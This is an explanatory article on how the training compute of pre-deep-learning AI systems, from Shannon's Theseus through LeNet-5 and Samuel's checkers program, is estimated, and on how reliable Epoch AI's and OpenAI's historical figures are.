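# Training compute of AI systems before deep learning, 1950 to 2010

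## What training compute is, and which early systems are counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to teach a machine-learning system from data or experience. Researchers use it to compare systems from different decades because they can count a system's operations if they have enough detail about it, whereas new algorithms and better data are difficult to track. The AI company OpenAI gave this reason in *AI and Compute* (2018).

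The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Theseus, the maze-solving mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built at Bell Laboratories in 1950, took 40 operations. By 2009 the larger neural networks took about 10^15 operations, and a few language models had already taken more. Deep learning, the approach based on many-layered neural networks, took hold from about 2010. The usual summary of the period before it is that training compute doubled about every two years, in step with Moore's law, because budgets stayed flat and each training run used a single machine. Whether that is accurate depends on what counts as training compute and which systems people later chose to include.

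### Units

The basic unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. Floating-point numbers have a movable decimal point, and many early machines did not use them. For older systems, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the institute fills in its database, counts integer operations instead. It counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A multiplication followed by an addition, the most common step in a neural network, counts as two FLOP. Some software counts the pair as one, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, so two counts of the same training run can differ by a factor of two.

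FLOP per second is a speed, and it relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relate to kilometres. A machine that performs 1,000 operations per second does 3.6 million in an hour, and a machine ten times as fast does the same work in six minutes. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for the plural and "FLOPS" for the speed. The word "compute" is hardly clearer. Barnett (2025), in a paper on AI governance, notes that it may be ambiguous and gives total operations, in FLOP, as one of its senses.

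OpenAI reports its totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that runs for a whole day at 10^15 operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the unit equals 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, and dividing by that number converts any total. Take the Mark I perceptron, a machine from the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory that learned to recognise simple images in the late 1950s. Epoch AI's figure for it is 6.9 × 10^5 FLOP:

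(6.9 × 10^5) ÷ (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 8 × 10^-15 petaflop/s-days

At a petaflop per second, the Mark I's training would take less than a billionth of a second. The petaflop/s-day suits recent systems, but plain FLOP is easier to read for old ones. The largest entry in Epoch AI's table is Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. Its training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly six million petaflop/s-days. That is about 7 × 10^20 times as much compute as the Mark I's training took.

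### What happens in training

A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights and adds up the results. A simple network with 1,000 weights therefore uses about 2,000 FLOP to process one input, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The weights start out more or less arbitrary, and training is the search for values that produce the right outputs.

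The search uses training examples, such as a picture of a handwritten digit paired with the correct answer, "7". For each example, the program computes an output, compares it with the answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Because each adjustment is small, the program usually goes through the whole collection many times. Each complete pass is called an epoch.

In a network with several layers, it is not obvious which weights to change, because the error is measured only at the output and most of the weights that caused it are in earlier layers. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to compute how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program then adjusts them all. Epoch AI estimates that this backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass that produced the output. Earlier machines, such as the Mark I, used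 simpler rules that adjusted a single layer. Systems other than neural networks learn other numbers, such as the word counts in a language model, and the operations used to find them are also training compute.

Training compute excludes the computation used to run a network after training, when its weights are fixed and each new input takes one forward pass, no matter how many inputs it processes. The excluded amount can be large. OpenAI judged in 2018 that most of the computing then going into neural networks was spent on running them. The distinction is slightly less clear for game-playing programs that learn by playing, where only the games a program plays to improve itself count as training.

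Training-compute figures also exclude failed attempts. Researchers often train a system several times, for instance with different numbers of layers, before they settle on a version. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) counts only the final run, because papers often leave the others out. A training-compute figure is therefore a minimum for the computing a project used, and it may be far below the total for a project with a lot of trial and error.

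### Moore's law, speed and price

Sevilla and colleagues state Moore's law as a doubling of transistor density roughly every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip, and their density is the number in a given area. The paper cites Gordon Moore's 1965 article, but in 1965 Moore put the rate at a doubling every year, and he revised it to every two years only in 1975.

Moore's law describes the density of transistors on a chip, though people often shorten it to "computers get twice as fast every two years". Speed also depends on how quickly the transistors switch and how many of them a designer devotes to arithmetic. Price-performance is the speed, or the total number of operations, that a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* treats it as a separate measure from training compute. Two machines sold in the same year with equally dense chips can differ widely in price-performance,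 because the buyer of a supercomputer pays extra for speed. A laboratory with a fixed budget has more reason to care about price-performance than about transistor size.

Training compute can also grow while all of these stay constant. A team can double it by running the same machine for two weeks instead of one, or by borrowing a second machine. So the observation that training compute doubled at about the rate of Moore's law doesn't by itself show that Moore's law explains the growth. That would require evidence that speed kept pace with density, that researchers could afford the faster machines, and that they kept running them for about as long as before. Moore's law can't explain growth at the very start of the record, because engineers didn't build the first integrated circuits until 1958, eight years after Theseus, and before then there was no chip density to increase.

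### Who compiled the figures

Three bodies of data cover the early systems, and they are less independent than the number suggests.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, covered 15 recent systems. A 2019 addendum, by Girish Sastry and colleagues, added ten older papers, going back to the perceptron. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. Because the second criterion selects for compute itself, the sample mainly reflects the high-compute systems of each period. For 1960, for example, Epoch AI's table lists a perceptron at 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP and ADALINE, a small learning machine from Stanford, at 6.6 × 10^3, about a hundred thousand times less. OpenAI's criteria would include the perceptron and probably exclude ADALINE.

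Sevilla and colleagues gathered a wider set of 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 onwards, though their growth estimate for the years up to 2010 uses only 19 of them. A system needed an explicit learning component, experimental results and an advance on the state of the art. It also needed some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, a place in the history of the field or deployment in a notable setting. Where several papers described the same system, they kept the most influential, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). Before fitting any trend, they dropped the five systems whose compute fell far below that of their contemporaries. They kept the unusually high ones because those interested them most.

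Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is still biased. It favours academic papers over closed commercial systems, work in English over work in other languages, and systems they consider notable, which tend to be large and recent. Experiments that used little compute are also harder to find from the 1960s than from the 2000s. A fuller search would mostly find more of the later ones, and they expect that this would make growth before 2010 look slightly slower than their estimate.

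Epoch AI's current database grew out of that paper and is now about thirty times the size. Epoch AI's *Records* gives 3,731 models, of which 1,429 have a figure for training compute. The conditions of entry, in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, are reliable documentation, a learning component and actual training. Two rulings on early work make the conditions concrete. SNARC, a machine that Marvin Minsky built in the early 1950s to learn by reinforcement, is in, although no paper of its own describes it, because other sources confirm that it existed. Minsky's thesis on the theory of such machines is out, since he trained nothing in it. (SNARC has no compute figure, so it adds nothing to any trend.)

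Epoch AI applies a further test for notability, which a model passes if it achieved state-of-the-art performance, is highly cited, has historical significance, had more than a million monthly users, or cost more than a million dollars to train in 2023 money. Staff can also add models at their discretion. Hardly any system from before 2010 can have qualified on users or cost, so the early ones are included mainly for their citations and reputation. Under the inclusion rules, a model needs more than 5,000 citations to qualify as highly cited, but the front page of the Epoch AI database still lists the 2022 paper's threshold of 1,000.

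Epoch AI describes its coverage of the early decades as quite sparse. In June 2026 its database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. The compilers had found the early models mostly in textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. The table that contains Theseus and the Mark I has roughly 120 systems from before 2010, and only about half of them have a compute figure.

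Textbooks preserve what later researchers found useful. A big training run that led nowhere, or that a company or an army kept to itself, is therefore unlikely to appear in any of these datasets, even though such a run might have been well above the trend. Agreement between the datasets is also weak evidence that a figure is correct, because two datasets that give the same figure for an old system may be sharing one estimate. Sevilla and colleagues used OpenAI's estimation techniques and drew on earlier collections, Epoch AI built on Sevilla and colleagues' work, and the charts in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* plot Epoch AI's numbers.

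### Systems that did not learn

All of these datasets concern learning systems, which leaves out much of the AI of the period. Expert systems, prominent in the 1970s and 1980s, applied if-then rules that programmers had drawn from human specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections, used computer time whenever it ran, but its developers wrote its rules by hand. It therefore had no training run to measure, and it does not appear in Epoch AI's table.

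Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, chose its moves by searching through enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves and scoring the resulting positions, largely with values its engineers had set by hand. Epoch AI's rule against algorithms that do not learn would seem to exclude it. Epoch AI still lists it, but with no figure for training compute, so it does not affect the trend. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 also searched ahead, but it adjusted its own scoring from experience. Epoch AI gives its training compute as 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP.

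Leaving out hand-built systems limits what the data can show about the history of AI. OpenAI says in its addendum that the field's booms and busts seem to have had little effect on training compute. This is less surprising given that the 1980s boom was largely in expert systems, whose funding and machines would not appear in a count of training runs.

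## How a compute figure is worked out from an old paper

Early papers rarely state how many operations the training took, so researchers have to estimate the number. Operation counting uses the size of the model and the number of examples it processed in training. The hardware-time method uses the speed of the computer and how long it ran. OpenAI used both methods in 2018. Sevilla and colleagues adopted them, as did Epoch AI, so almost every figure for an early system comes from one or the other.

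### Operation counting

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual for the people who fill in the database, puts operation counting in one line:

training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × epochs

A connection is a link between two units of a network. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition that each connection requires.

The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and a backward pass that takes twice as much compute, because backpropagation uses each connection once to carry the error back to the earlier unit and once to calculate how much to change its weight. Multiplying the number of examples by the number of epochs gives the number of times the network ran both passes.

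Connections are easy to confuse with weights. In the simplest networks, every connection has its own weight, so the two counts are equal. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a single weight can serve hundreds of connections. According to Epoch AI, the formula reduces to 6 × parameters × examples × epochs for today's transformer-based language models, where parameters are essentially the weights. Someone who applies this version to a convolutional network will get a figure several times too low.

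Even with the right inputs, the formula is an approximation. For example, it leaves out the step that turns each unit's summed input into an output. The factor of 3 applies only to backpropagation, so for a system that learned by another rule, the estimator has to count the steps in the procedure. For the older systems it studied, OpenAI reimplemented the models where it could and used a program to count the steps.

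Operation counting is especially useful for old papers because it doesn't require any knowledge of the computer. Epoch AI prefers it whenever a paper has enough detail, because the alternative usually depends on a guess about how much of the computer's capacity was used.

### The hardware-time method

The hardware-time method also multiplies four numbers:

training compute = machines × peak speed × running time in seconds × utilisation

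Peak speed is the highest rate at which a processor could do arithmetic under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that rate the program achieved. It is always below 100%, because a processor spends part of its time waiting for numbers from memory or running instructions that involve no arithmetic, such as keeping track of its place in a loop. Machines that work together also wait for one another.

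Papers seldom report utilisation. OpenAI assumed 33% for graphics chips and 17% for ordinary processors, "based on our own experience", unless it had better information. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, provides some support for the 33%. It trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At 33% utilisation that comes to 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP, and operation counting gives 4.7 × 10^17. OpenAI published both calculations for four other systems, and the results differed by 11% to 47%.

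All five of those systems ran on graphics chips in 2012 or later. OpenAI published no such comparison for its assumption of 17% utilisation on ordinary processors, which most researchers used before 2010. Where utilisation is missing, Epoch AI now estimates it from comparable models of a similar date. That works well for recent systems, but few runs from the 1980s are documented well enough to compare with.

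### LeNet-5, a figure that holds up

LeNet-5 is a convolutional network for reading handwritten digits, built at AT&T and used commercially to read bank checks. It makes a good test of both methods because LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, reported nearly everything an estimator needs. The connections, layer by layer, are:

| Layer | Connections |
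|---|---|
| First convolution | 122,304 |
| First subsampling | 5,880 |
| Second convolution | 151,600 |
| Second subsampling | 2,000 |
| Third convolution | 48,120 |
| Fully connected layer | 10,164 |
| Output (10 units with 84 inputs each) | 840 |
| Total | 340,908 |

The paper gives 156,000 for the second convolution and 345,308 for the total. But it also gives 1,516 weights for this layer, and the network applies each of them at 100 positions, which makes 151,600. The 156,000 is probably a slip, and correcting it changes the total by only about 1%.

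The training set had 60,000 images, and each training session went through it 20 times:

340,908 × 2 × 3 × 60,000 × 20 ≈ 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP

Epoch AI's table lists 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP, about 14% more, which would correspond to roughly 390,000 connections. Elsewhere, the 1998 paper reports that a competing method needed 650,000 multiply-adds per digit, about 60% more than LeNet-5. That puts LeNet-5 at about 400,000 and its training at 2.9 × 10^12 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure. However, the factor of 3 may overstate the total by up to 12%, because training doesn't require propagating the error from the first layer back to the pixels. These differences are small on a chart that spans more than ten powers of ten.

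Using LeNet-5's 60,000 weights in place of its connections would give 4.3 × 10^11 FLOP, almost six times too little. LeCun and colleagues also trained a version on the 60,000 original images plus 540,000 distorted copies. For that version, multiplying 600,000 images by 20 passes would give ten times too much, because they kept the training session the same length, so the network saw each image only about twice.

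The hardware-time method is much less accurate here. Training took two to three days of processor time on a single 200 MHz R10000 chip in a Silicon Graphics server. If the chip could complete one addition and one multiplication per clock cycle, its peak was 400 million FLOP per second. Two and a half days at 17% utilisation would then come to 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP, six times the counted figure. The two figures would match only if utilisation were about 3%.

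The 3% figure is low but believable. The team wrote its software in its own dialect of Lisp, which was compiled to C, and the network's convolutions consist of many short sums over 5 by 5 patches, which are awkward for a processor. If 3% was at all typical of research code in the 1990s, using OpenAI's 17% will overstate the compute of systems from that time, sometimes by a lot.

### The 1989 zip-code network, a figure that does not

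Nine years earlier, an overlapping team had trained a smaller convolutional network to read digits from zip codes on US mail. The paper is LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*. Andrej Karpathy, a machine-learning researcher who rebuilt the network in 2022, believes it to be the earliest real-world use of a neural network trained from end to end with backpropagation. It had about 65,000 connections and 9,760 weights. The training set held 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, and the team went through it 23 times:

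65,000 × 2 × 3 × 7,291 × 23 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP

Epoch AI's table has 1.5 × 10^12, which is 23 times as much.

The table's figure of 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP may have been worked out from the running time. The network trained for three days (259,200 seconds) on a Sun-4/260 workstation, which would have had to average 5.8 million FLOP per second to reach that total. At 17% utilisation, that implies a peak of 34 million FLOP per second. The Sun's processor ran at under 17 MHz, so it would have had to complete two floating-point operations in every clock cycle, which isn't credible for a 1980s workstation. The calculation works only if the peak was close to 5.8 million FLOP per second and the estimate left out utilisation. In that case, 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP is what the workstation could have done in three days at full speed, and the training used only a fraction of that. The counted figure would put utilisation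 at about 4%, close to the 3% for LeNet-5.

A simpler explanation is that someone counted the passes twice. The two figures differ by a factor of 23, which is also the number of passes. Karpathy gives the total number of times the network saw an example as 167,693, which is 7,291 × 23. If someone mistook that total for the size of the training set and multiplied it by 23 again, the result would be 1.5 × 10^12, the figure in the table. The match could be a coincidence, but this seems the most likely source of the error.

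A double count would also explain why the zip-code network's entry clashes with the one for a sister network, which the same group published within days of it. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained the sister network, described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, on the same 7,291 handwritten digits plus 2,549 printed ones. The group's convolutional network of that period, later called LeNet-1, needed about 100,000 multiply-adds per image, so the sister network was probably the larger of the two. It also had more training examples, yet the table gives it 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP, an eighth of the zip-code network's figure. By operation counting, 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP corresponds to about 30 passes, which is an ordinary number.

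LeCun and colleagues wrote in the 1998 paper that a recogniser as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training in 1989. Training LeNet-5 would take about five days at 5.8 million FLOP per second, or about 16 weeks at 250,000 FLOP per second, the speed that the counted figure implies for the Sun. "Several weeks" is too vague to establish how fast the machines were, but it is hard to reconcile with five days.

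### Karpathy's reproduction

Karpathy's reproduction is the best check on the counted figure, because he had to specify every part of the network to run it. His version takes about 64,000 multiply-adds per image, in line with the 65,000 connections. He trained it for the same 23 passes, and it misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. So about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP is enough to train a network of this design to roughly the accuracy the team reported in 1989.

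Karpathy's reproduction is approximate. He believes the original images are lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, the dataset used to train LeNet-5. He had to guess how two of the layers connect, because the paper mentions a connection scheme without describing it. He also used a simpler training procedure. The original used a variant of Newton's method, which needs extra calculation to set the size of each adjustment. But even if this extra calculation had doubled the computation per example, the table's figure would still be more than ten times too high.

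The reproduction also shows that the hardware-time method can greatly overestimate compute. Training took 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, about 3,000 times faster than on the Sun. It ran more slowly on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip with a peak of about 20 trillion FLOP per second, because the network was too small and processed too few examples at a time to use much of the chip's capacity. Someone who knew only that the run took at least 90 seconds on an A100, and who assumed OpenAI's 33% utilization, would estimate 6 × 10^14 FLOP or more, about 9,000 times the true amount.

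Replacing the table's figures with the counted ones changes the growth in training compute over the nine years between the zip-code network and LeNet-5 from less than twofold to almost fortyfold. The zip-code network also has the highest figure in the table for any system up to 1989, but at the counted figure of 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP it would rank below its sister network.

### Errors particular to the period

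Both of these networks ran on digital computers with floating-point arithmetic, and their makers documented them well. Many older systems either did not run on such computers or were not well documented.

Epoch AI counts whole-number operations the same way as other operations. This is reasonable for operation counting, but it can distort estimates made with the hardware-time method. The speed of an old machine is often quoted in instructions per second, and a machine without floating-point circuits might need dozens of instructions for one floating-point multiplication. Treating instructions as FLOP could then inflate an estimate by more than a factor of ten. Analogue hardware such as the Mark I perceptron used electrical currents to add, so it has no separate operations to count. An estimator can only work out what a digital computer would have needed for the same job.

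Information about running time and equipment is scarcer still. Epoch AI's table doesn't give the number of processors for any system before 2005, and its first large numbers, 400 and 1,500 machines, are for Google's language models of 2007. The number of processors is one of the four inputs to the hardware-time method, so for most of the period the estimator has to assume a single machine. That assumption is usually safe, but a running time measured on a shared computer may include hours the machine spent running other people's programs.

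When counting operations, the estimator has to guess the number of passes if the paper omits it, and any error in the guess carries through to the result. Poor copies can also introduce errors. Karpathy suspected that his copy of the 1989 paper had lost its decimal points, so that 2.5 looked like "2 5", and perhaps a square root sign. He was trying to recover how the team had set the initial weights, which doesn't affect the compute, but a lost decimal point in the number of examples would change the estimate.

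By convention, compute figures exclude trial runs. LeCun and colleagues report training several versions of LeNet-5, with 20 passes for each, and also training it on smaller sets of 15,000 and 30,000 images to see how much the amount of data mattered. The figure of 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP covers only one training session.

Karpathy's experiments give an idea of how much computing the rule can leave out. After reproducing the 1989 result, he improved the network with modern techniques until it misread only 32 test digits. The final run took 80 passes, and the runs he reports leading up to it add up to about 129. A database entry for his best network would therefore omit more than half of the computing behind it, even without counting any runs he didn't write up.

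Leaving out trial runs affects the estimated growth rate only if their share of a project's computing changed over time, which it may well have. A researcher whose program takes three days can try far fewer versions in a month than one whose program takes an hour. If trial runs took up a larger share as machines got faster, the total computing per project grew faster than the computing used in final runs.

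### How wide the margins are

The people who compiled these figures give quite different margins of error. The last column of the table below converts each margin into time, using the usual summary that compute doubled every two years. An error of a factor of two then has the same effect as misdating a system by two years.

| Source | Margin, up or down | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, recent systems | factor of 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
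| OpenAI, systems before 2012 | about a factor of 10 | 7 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | factor of 2 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, "Confident" | factor of 3 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, "Likely" | factor of 10 | 7 |
| Epoch AI, "Speculative" | factor of 30 | 10 |

OpenAI used a wider margin of error for the older systems because computer designs varied more in those decades and many papers left out details of the equipment. It aimed for estimates within a factor of ten, but did not derive that figure from a test.

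Sevilla and colleagues chose their factor of two after estimating the compute of a few papers by both methods and finding that the results differed by about that much. To calculate the uncertainty of their growth rates, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times on resampled data and multiplied each system's compute by a random number between one half and two. They applied this range to every system from 1952 to 2022, but only a well-documented paper allows both methods, so the comparison provides little evidence about the error in estimates from papers that barely allow one. Even for LeNet-5, which is very well documented, the two methods differ by a factor of six if the estimator assumes 17% utilisation.

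Random errors in these estimates tend to cancel out across many systems, but errors that consistently run in one direction do not. If estimators overstated utilisation for the early machines and estimated it correctly for the later ones, the early figures would be too high and growth would look slower than it was.

Epoch AI's labels are the most informative of the three because they vary from system to system. In the older guide, "Confident" meant that the sources reported every input, and "Speculative" meant that the estimate rested on several assumptions that could be wrong. Epoch AI has since added numerical ranges to the labels, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. Each label covers a system's compute, parameter count and dataset size together, and reflects whichever is least certain. A system may therefore be labelled "Speculative" because its dataset size is doubtful,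 even if its compute figure is sound.

The confidence labels don't account for calculation errors. For the 1989 zip-code network, the numbers of connections, examples and passes are all known, so under Epoch AI's rules an estimate like that qualifies as "Confident", meaning within a factor of three. Yet the figure in the table is wrong by a factor of 23. Under the older guide, reviewers check whether a new entry has much more or less compute than others from the same year, but they don't have to redo all of the work. Sevilla and colleagues warn that their own dataset probably contains mistakes. If an argument about the trend depends heavily on one system, it is worth recalculating that system's figure from the original paper.

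## The first learning machines, 1950 to 1985

Epoch AI's table lists 26 systems from 1950 to 1984 and gives a compute figure for 13 of them. Three of the 13 (Theseus, the Mark I perceptron and ADALINE) were electrical devices that did no digital arithmetic, so their figures are estimates of the computation a digital computer would have needed to do the same job. Most of the others were programs, and some of their figures seem to come from multiplying a computer's speed by its running time. In both groups, the figures depend heavily on what the estimator counted.

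### Relays, knobs and motors

Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) notes that Shannon's mouse Theseus could find its way through a maze and remember it. The maze was a 5 by 5 grid of squares with partitions that Shannon could move. The memory was a bank of relays under the floor, which are switches that an electric current opens or closes. On its first run, the mouse tried the directions out of each square in turn until it found an open one, and the relays stored the direction in which it last left the square. On the next run, it followed the stored directions straight to the goal. Each learning step therefore set two relays, since two on-off switches can distinguish four directions.

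This process involves no additions or multiplications. The figure of 40 FLOP probably comes from the layout of the maze. A 5 by 5 grid has 40 boundaries between neighbouring squares, each of which may or may not hold a partition, and the figure would count one operation per boundary. That measures how much there was to learn about the maze, but the work of learning it would vary from run to run, because the mouse could bump into one partition several times and never reach another. Sevilla and colleagues start their trend in 1952, so Theseus does not affect it.

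Bernard Widrow and his student Ted Hoff built ADALINE at Stanford in 1960. It was a box with 16 switches in a 4 by 4 grid, on which an operator could set up a crude letter. Each switch contributed +1 or -1, multiplied by a weight that the operator set with a knob, and a 17th weight added a constant. A meter showed the difference between the sum and the desired answer. To train the machine, the operator turned every knob by the same small amount, each in the direction that reduced the error, and then set up the next pattern.

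On a digital computer, calculating one output would take 17 multiplications and about 17 additions, and a correction would take about as many operations again. That is about 68 FLOP per pattern, so the table's 6.6 × 10^3 FLOP corresponds to roughly 100 patterns, or 1,700 turns of a knob. This estimate is the smallest in the table apart from the one for Theseus, and one of the most credible.

The Mark I perceptron had 400 photocells, whose signals went through fixed, more or less random wiring to 512 "association units", and from there through adjustable weights to eight response units. Each weight was a potentiometer, a resistor with a movable contact. When the machine gave a wrong answer, motors turned the potentiometers of the association units that had been active for that picture.

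Each potentiometer performed a multiplication, since the current through it depended on both the incoming voltage and the position of its contact, and the currents added where wires joined. All of this happened at once and continuously. For a single response unit, a program would need 512 multiplications and 512 additions per picture, and up to 512 more additions for a correction. At that rate, the table's 6.9 × 10^5 FLOP would cover about 450 pictures. A program would also have to compute which association units were active, and the fixed wiring had up to 16,000 connections. If the estimator also counts one addition per connection, the same total covers only about 40 pictures.

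### The perceptron's two figures

The table has a second perceptron from the same laboratory, dated March 1960, with 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP, just over a thousand times the Mark I's figure. If compute doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes 20 years, so it matters a good deal which of the two a chart starts from.

The second entry is a different piece of work. In March 1960 Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, published a set of experiments in which he simulated perceptrons on an IBM 704, a large scientific computer of the time. The 704 could do about 12,000 floating-point additions per second, and at that speed 7.2 × 10^8 operations take 60,000 seconds, or exactly 1,000 minutes. Such a round number suggests that the estimator used the hardware-time method. (The 704 could also execute about 40,000 simple instructions per second, and at that speed the total comes to exactly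 five hours, which is just as round. The total alone can't show which speed the estimator used.)

Epoch AI's figure for the Mark I seems to come from a different source, and may well have been read off the chart of the historical series in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The series starts with a perceptron, and the lowest label on the chart's scale is 10^-14 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^5 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is 0.8 × 10^-14 in the same unit. OpenAI counted operations for the chart where it could.

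If that is right, the thousandfold gap exists mostly because the two figures include different things. The operation count covers only the network's arithmetic, while machine time covers everything the 704 did, including generating the random wiring, working out each association unit's response, moving numbers in and out of memory and keeping score. Machine time may also cover several experiments, although estimates usually count only the final training run. Neither figure is wrong in the way the zip-code network's figure is, but a chart should not present them as measures of the same thing.

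The dates are also doubtful. Epoch AI dates the Mark I to January 1957, when Rosenblatt issued the report that proposed the perceptron, but the machine did not exist yet. OpenAI dates the perceptron it lists to 1959.

### Pandemonium

Oliver Selfridge described Pandemonium, a scheme for recognising patterns, at a conference in 1958 and published it in 1959. Epoch AI's entry is for its application to Morse code. Morse sent by hand is hard to read automatically because the lengths of the dots and dashes vary between operators and even within a message.

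Selfridge divided the program into small independent parts called demons. Each demon in the first layer computed one feature of the signal. The second layer had one demon for each possible answer, which added up the features using its own weights, and the program chose the answer with the highest total. The program learned by a form of hill climbing, in which it changed the weights slightly and kept the change if it then made fewer mistakes. Selfridge also proposed that the program discard features that contributed little and generate new ones from those that were useful.

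Hill climbing takes many operations because the program has to process a batch of examples to find out whether a change was an improvement. Performing 6.0 × 10^8 FLOP would take about 14 hours at 12,000 operations per second, or a little over four hours at 40,000. This total is close to the figures for the simulated perceptron and Arthur Samuel's checkers program. A large computer of the late 1950s could do each of the three computations in roughly a day or less.

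### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel, an IBM engineer who worked on machine learning in his spare time, built the best documented of the early systems. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two ways for a program to improve with experience and includes enough timings to check the compute figure by several methods.

The basic program chose a move by looking ahead. It generated the possible moves, the replies to them and so on, usually to a depth of three to 20 moves, and went deeper where captures were pending. It then scored the final positions and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. Samuel usually limited the machine to about 30 seconds per move.

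His first method was rote learning. The program saved the positions that came up in play, along with their look-ahead scores. If a saved position turned up at the end of a later three-move search, its score already reflected three further moves, so the search was in effect six moves deep. The program could then save the score from that search too, so the effective depth could keep increasing.

When every line of play led to a win, Samuel's program had no basis for choosing the shortest one and could keep moving without ever winning, so he reduced each score slightly for every move of delay. To keep the collection of stored positions manageable, he gave each position an age. The program halved the age whenever it used the position, otherwise raised it at intervals, and deleted positions that grew too old.

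By 1959 the magnetic tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice, and estimated that improving the middle game significantly would require at least 20 times as many positions. Rote learning doesn't adjust weights, so its computation consists of playing games and a lot of sorting and searching. Samuel did not report how many hours this took.

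The second method, which he called generalisation, changed how the program scored the board. The score was a weighted sum of measurements such as mobility or control of the centre. The program used 16 of these terms at any time and kept 22 more in reserve. A further term, for the advantage in pieces, was fixed to give the program a constant indication of what winning meant.

The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during the game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha accumulated three losses, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero to try to get Alpha out of a dead end.

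A single learning step worked as follows:

1. Alpha stored the score it had given the board at its previous turn.
2. It looked ahead from the current position and obtained a new score, which was more trustworthy because it took later moves into account.
3. It subtracted the old score from the new one. A positive difference meant that the old score had been too pessimistic, so the terms that had counted in Alpha's favour deserved more weight. A negative difference meant the reverse.
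4. For each term, it updated a running average of how often the sign of the term had agreed with the sign of the difference, and it set the weights from these averages.

With C as the running average for one term and N as the number of times the program had used the term, the update was

C(new) = C(old) + (±1 - C(old)) ÷ N

where the sign is plus for agreement and minus for disagreement. Samuel kept N between 16 and 256, so that a new term could not swing wildly and an old one could still change. He also rounded the weights to powers of two. The term with the lowest average received a black mark after each move, and after eight marks it went to the back of the reserve list.

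In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and by the end observers called it a better-than-average player. But its learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms had the largest weight at one time or another. Samuel made the rule more cautious and replaced terms less often. In the first 28 games of a second series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. After 28 games, the program with generalisation still could not win with two kings against one king in a double corner, an ending that rote learning handles easily.

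### Ten hours on an IBM 704

Samuel wrote that learning took 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. At the 704's 12,000 floating-point additions per second, ten hours gives:

12,000 × 36,000 seconds = 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP

This is the figure in Epoch AI's table. The ten hours are also consistent with the rest of the paper. The games averaged 68 moves, so 28 games had about 1,900 moves, and ten hours allows about 19 seconds per move, which is within the 30-second limit. The figure therefore covers about one series of games and leaves out the earlier series, the rote learning and the attempts that Samuel abandoned.

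The number of operations is less certain than the hours. The program did very little floating-point arithmetic, but multiplying by 12,000 treats the 704 as if it did nothing but floating-point additions at full speed. Samuel usually avoided multiplication, using shifts and logical operations instead where he could. He represented the board as a few 36-bit words, with one bit for each square, so four instructions could find every forward move to the right for all of a player's pieces at once. It is unclear whether a logical operation on 32 squares should count as one operation or 32.

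Samuel reported that one routine executed 16 instructions in 408 microseconds, or about 39,000 instructions per second. Making a move, finding the next moves and scoring a position with 16 terms took 11.6 milliseconds, so the program could process at most about 3.1 million positions in ten hours. Each score needed 16 multiplications and 16 additions. Over 42 games of the second series, Samuel recorded 1,039 sets of adjustments, each involving up to 16 terms and perhaps three operations per term.

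| What the count includes | Operations |
|---|---|
| Adjustments to the running averages, 42 games | 5 × 10^4 |
| Weighted sums used to score positions, ten hours | 1.0 × 10^8 |
| Ten hours at the speed of floating-point addition | 4.3 × 10^8 |
| All instructions in ten hours | 1.4 × 10^9 |

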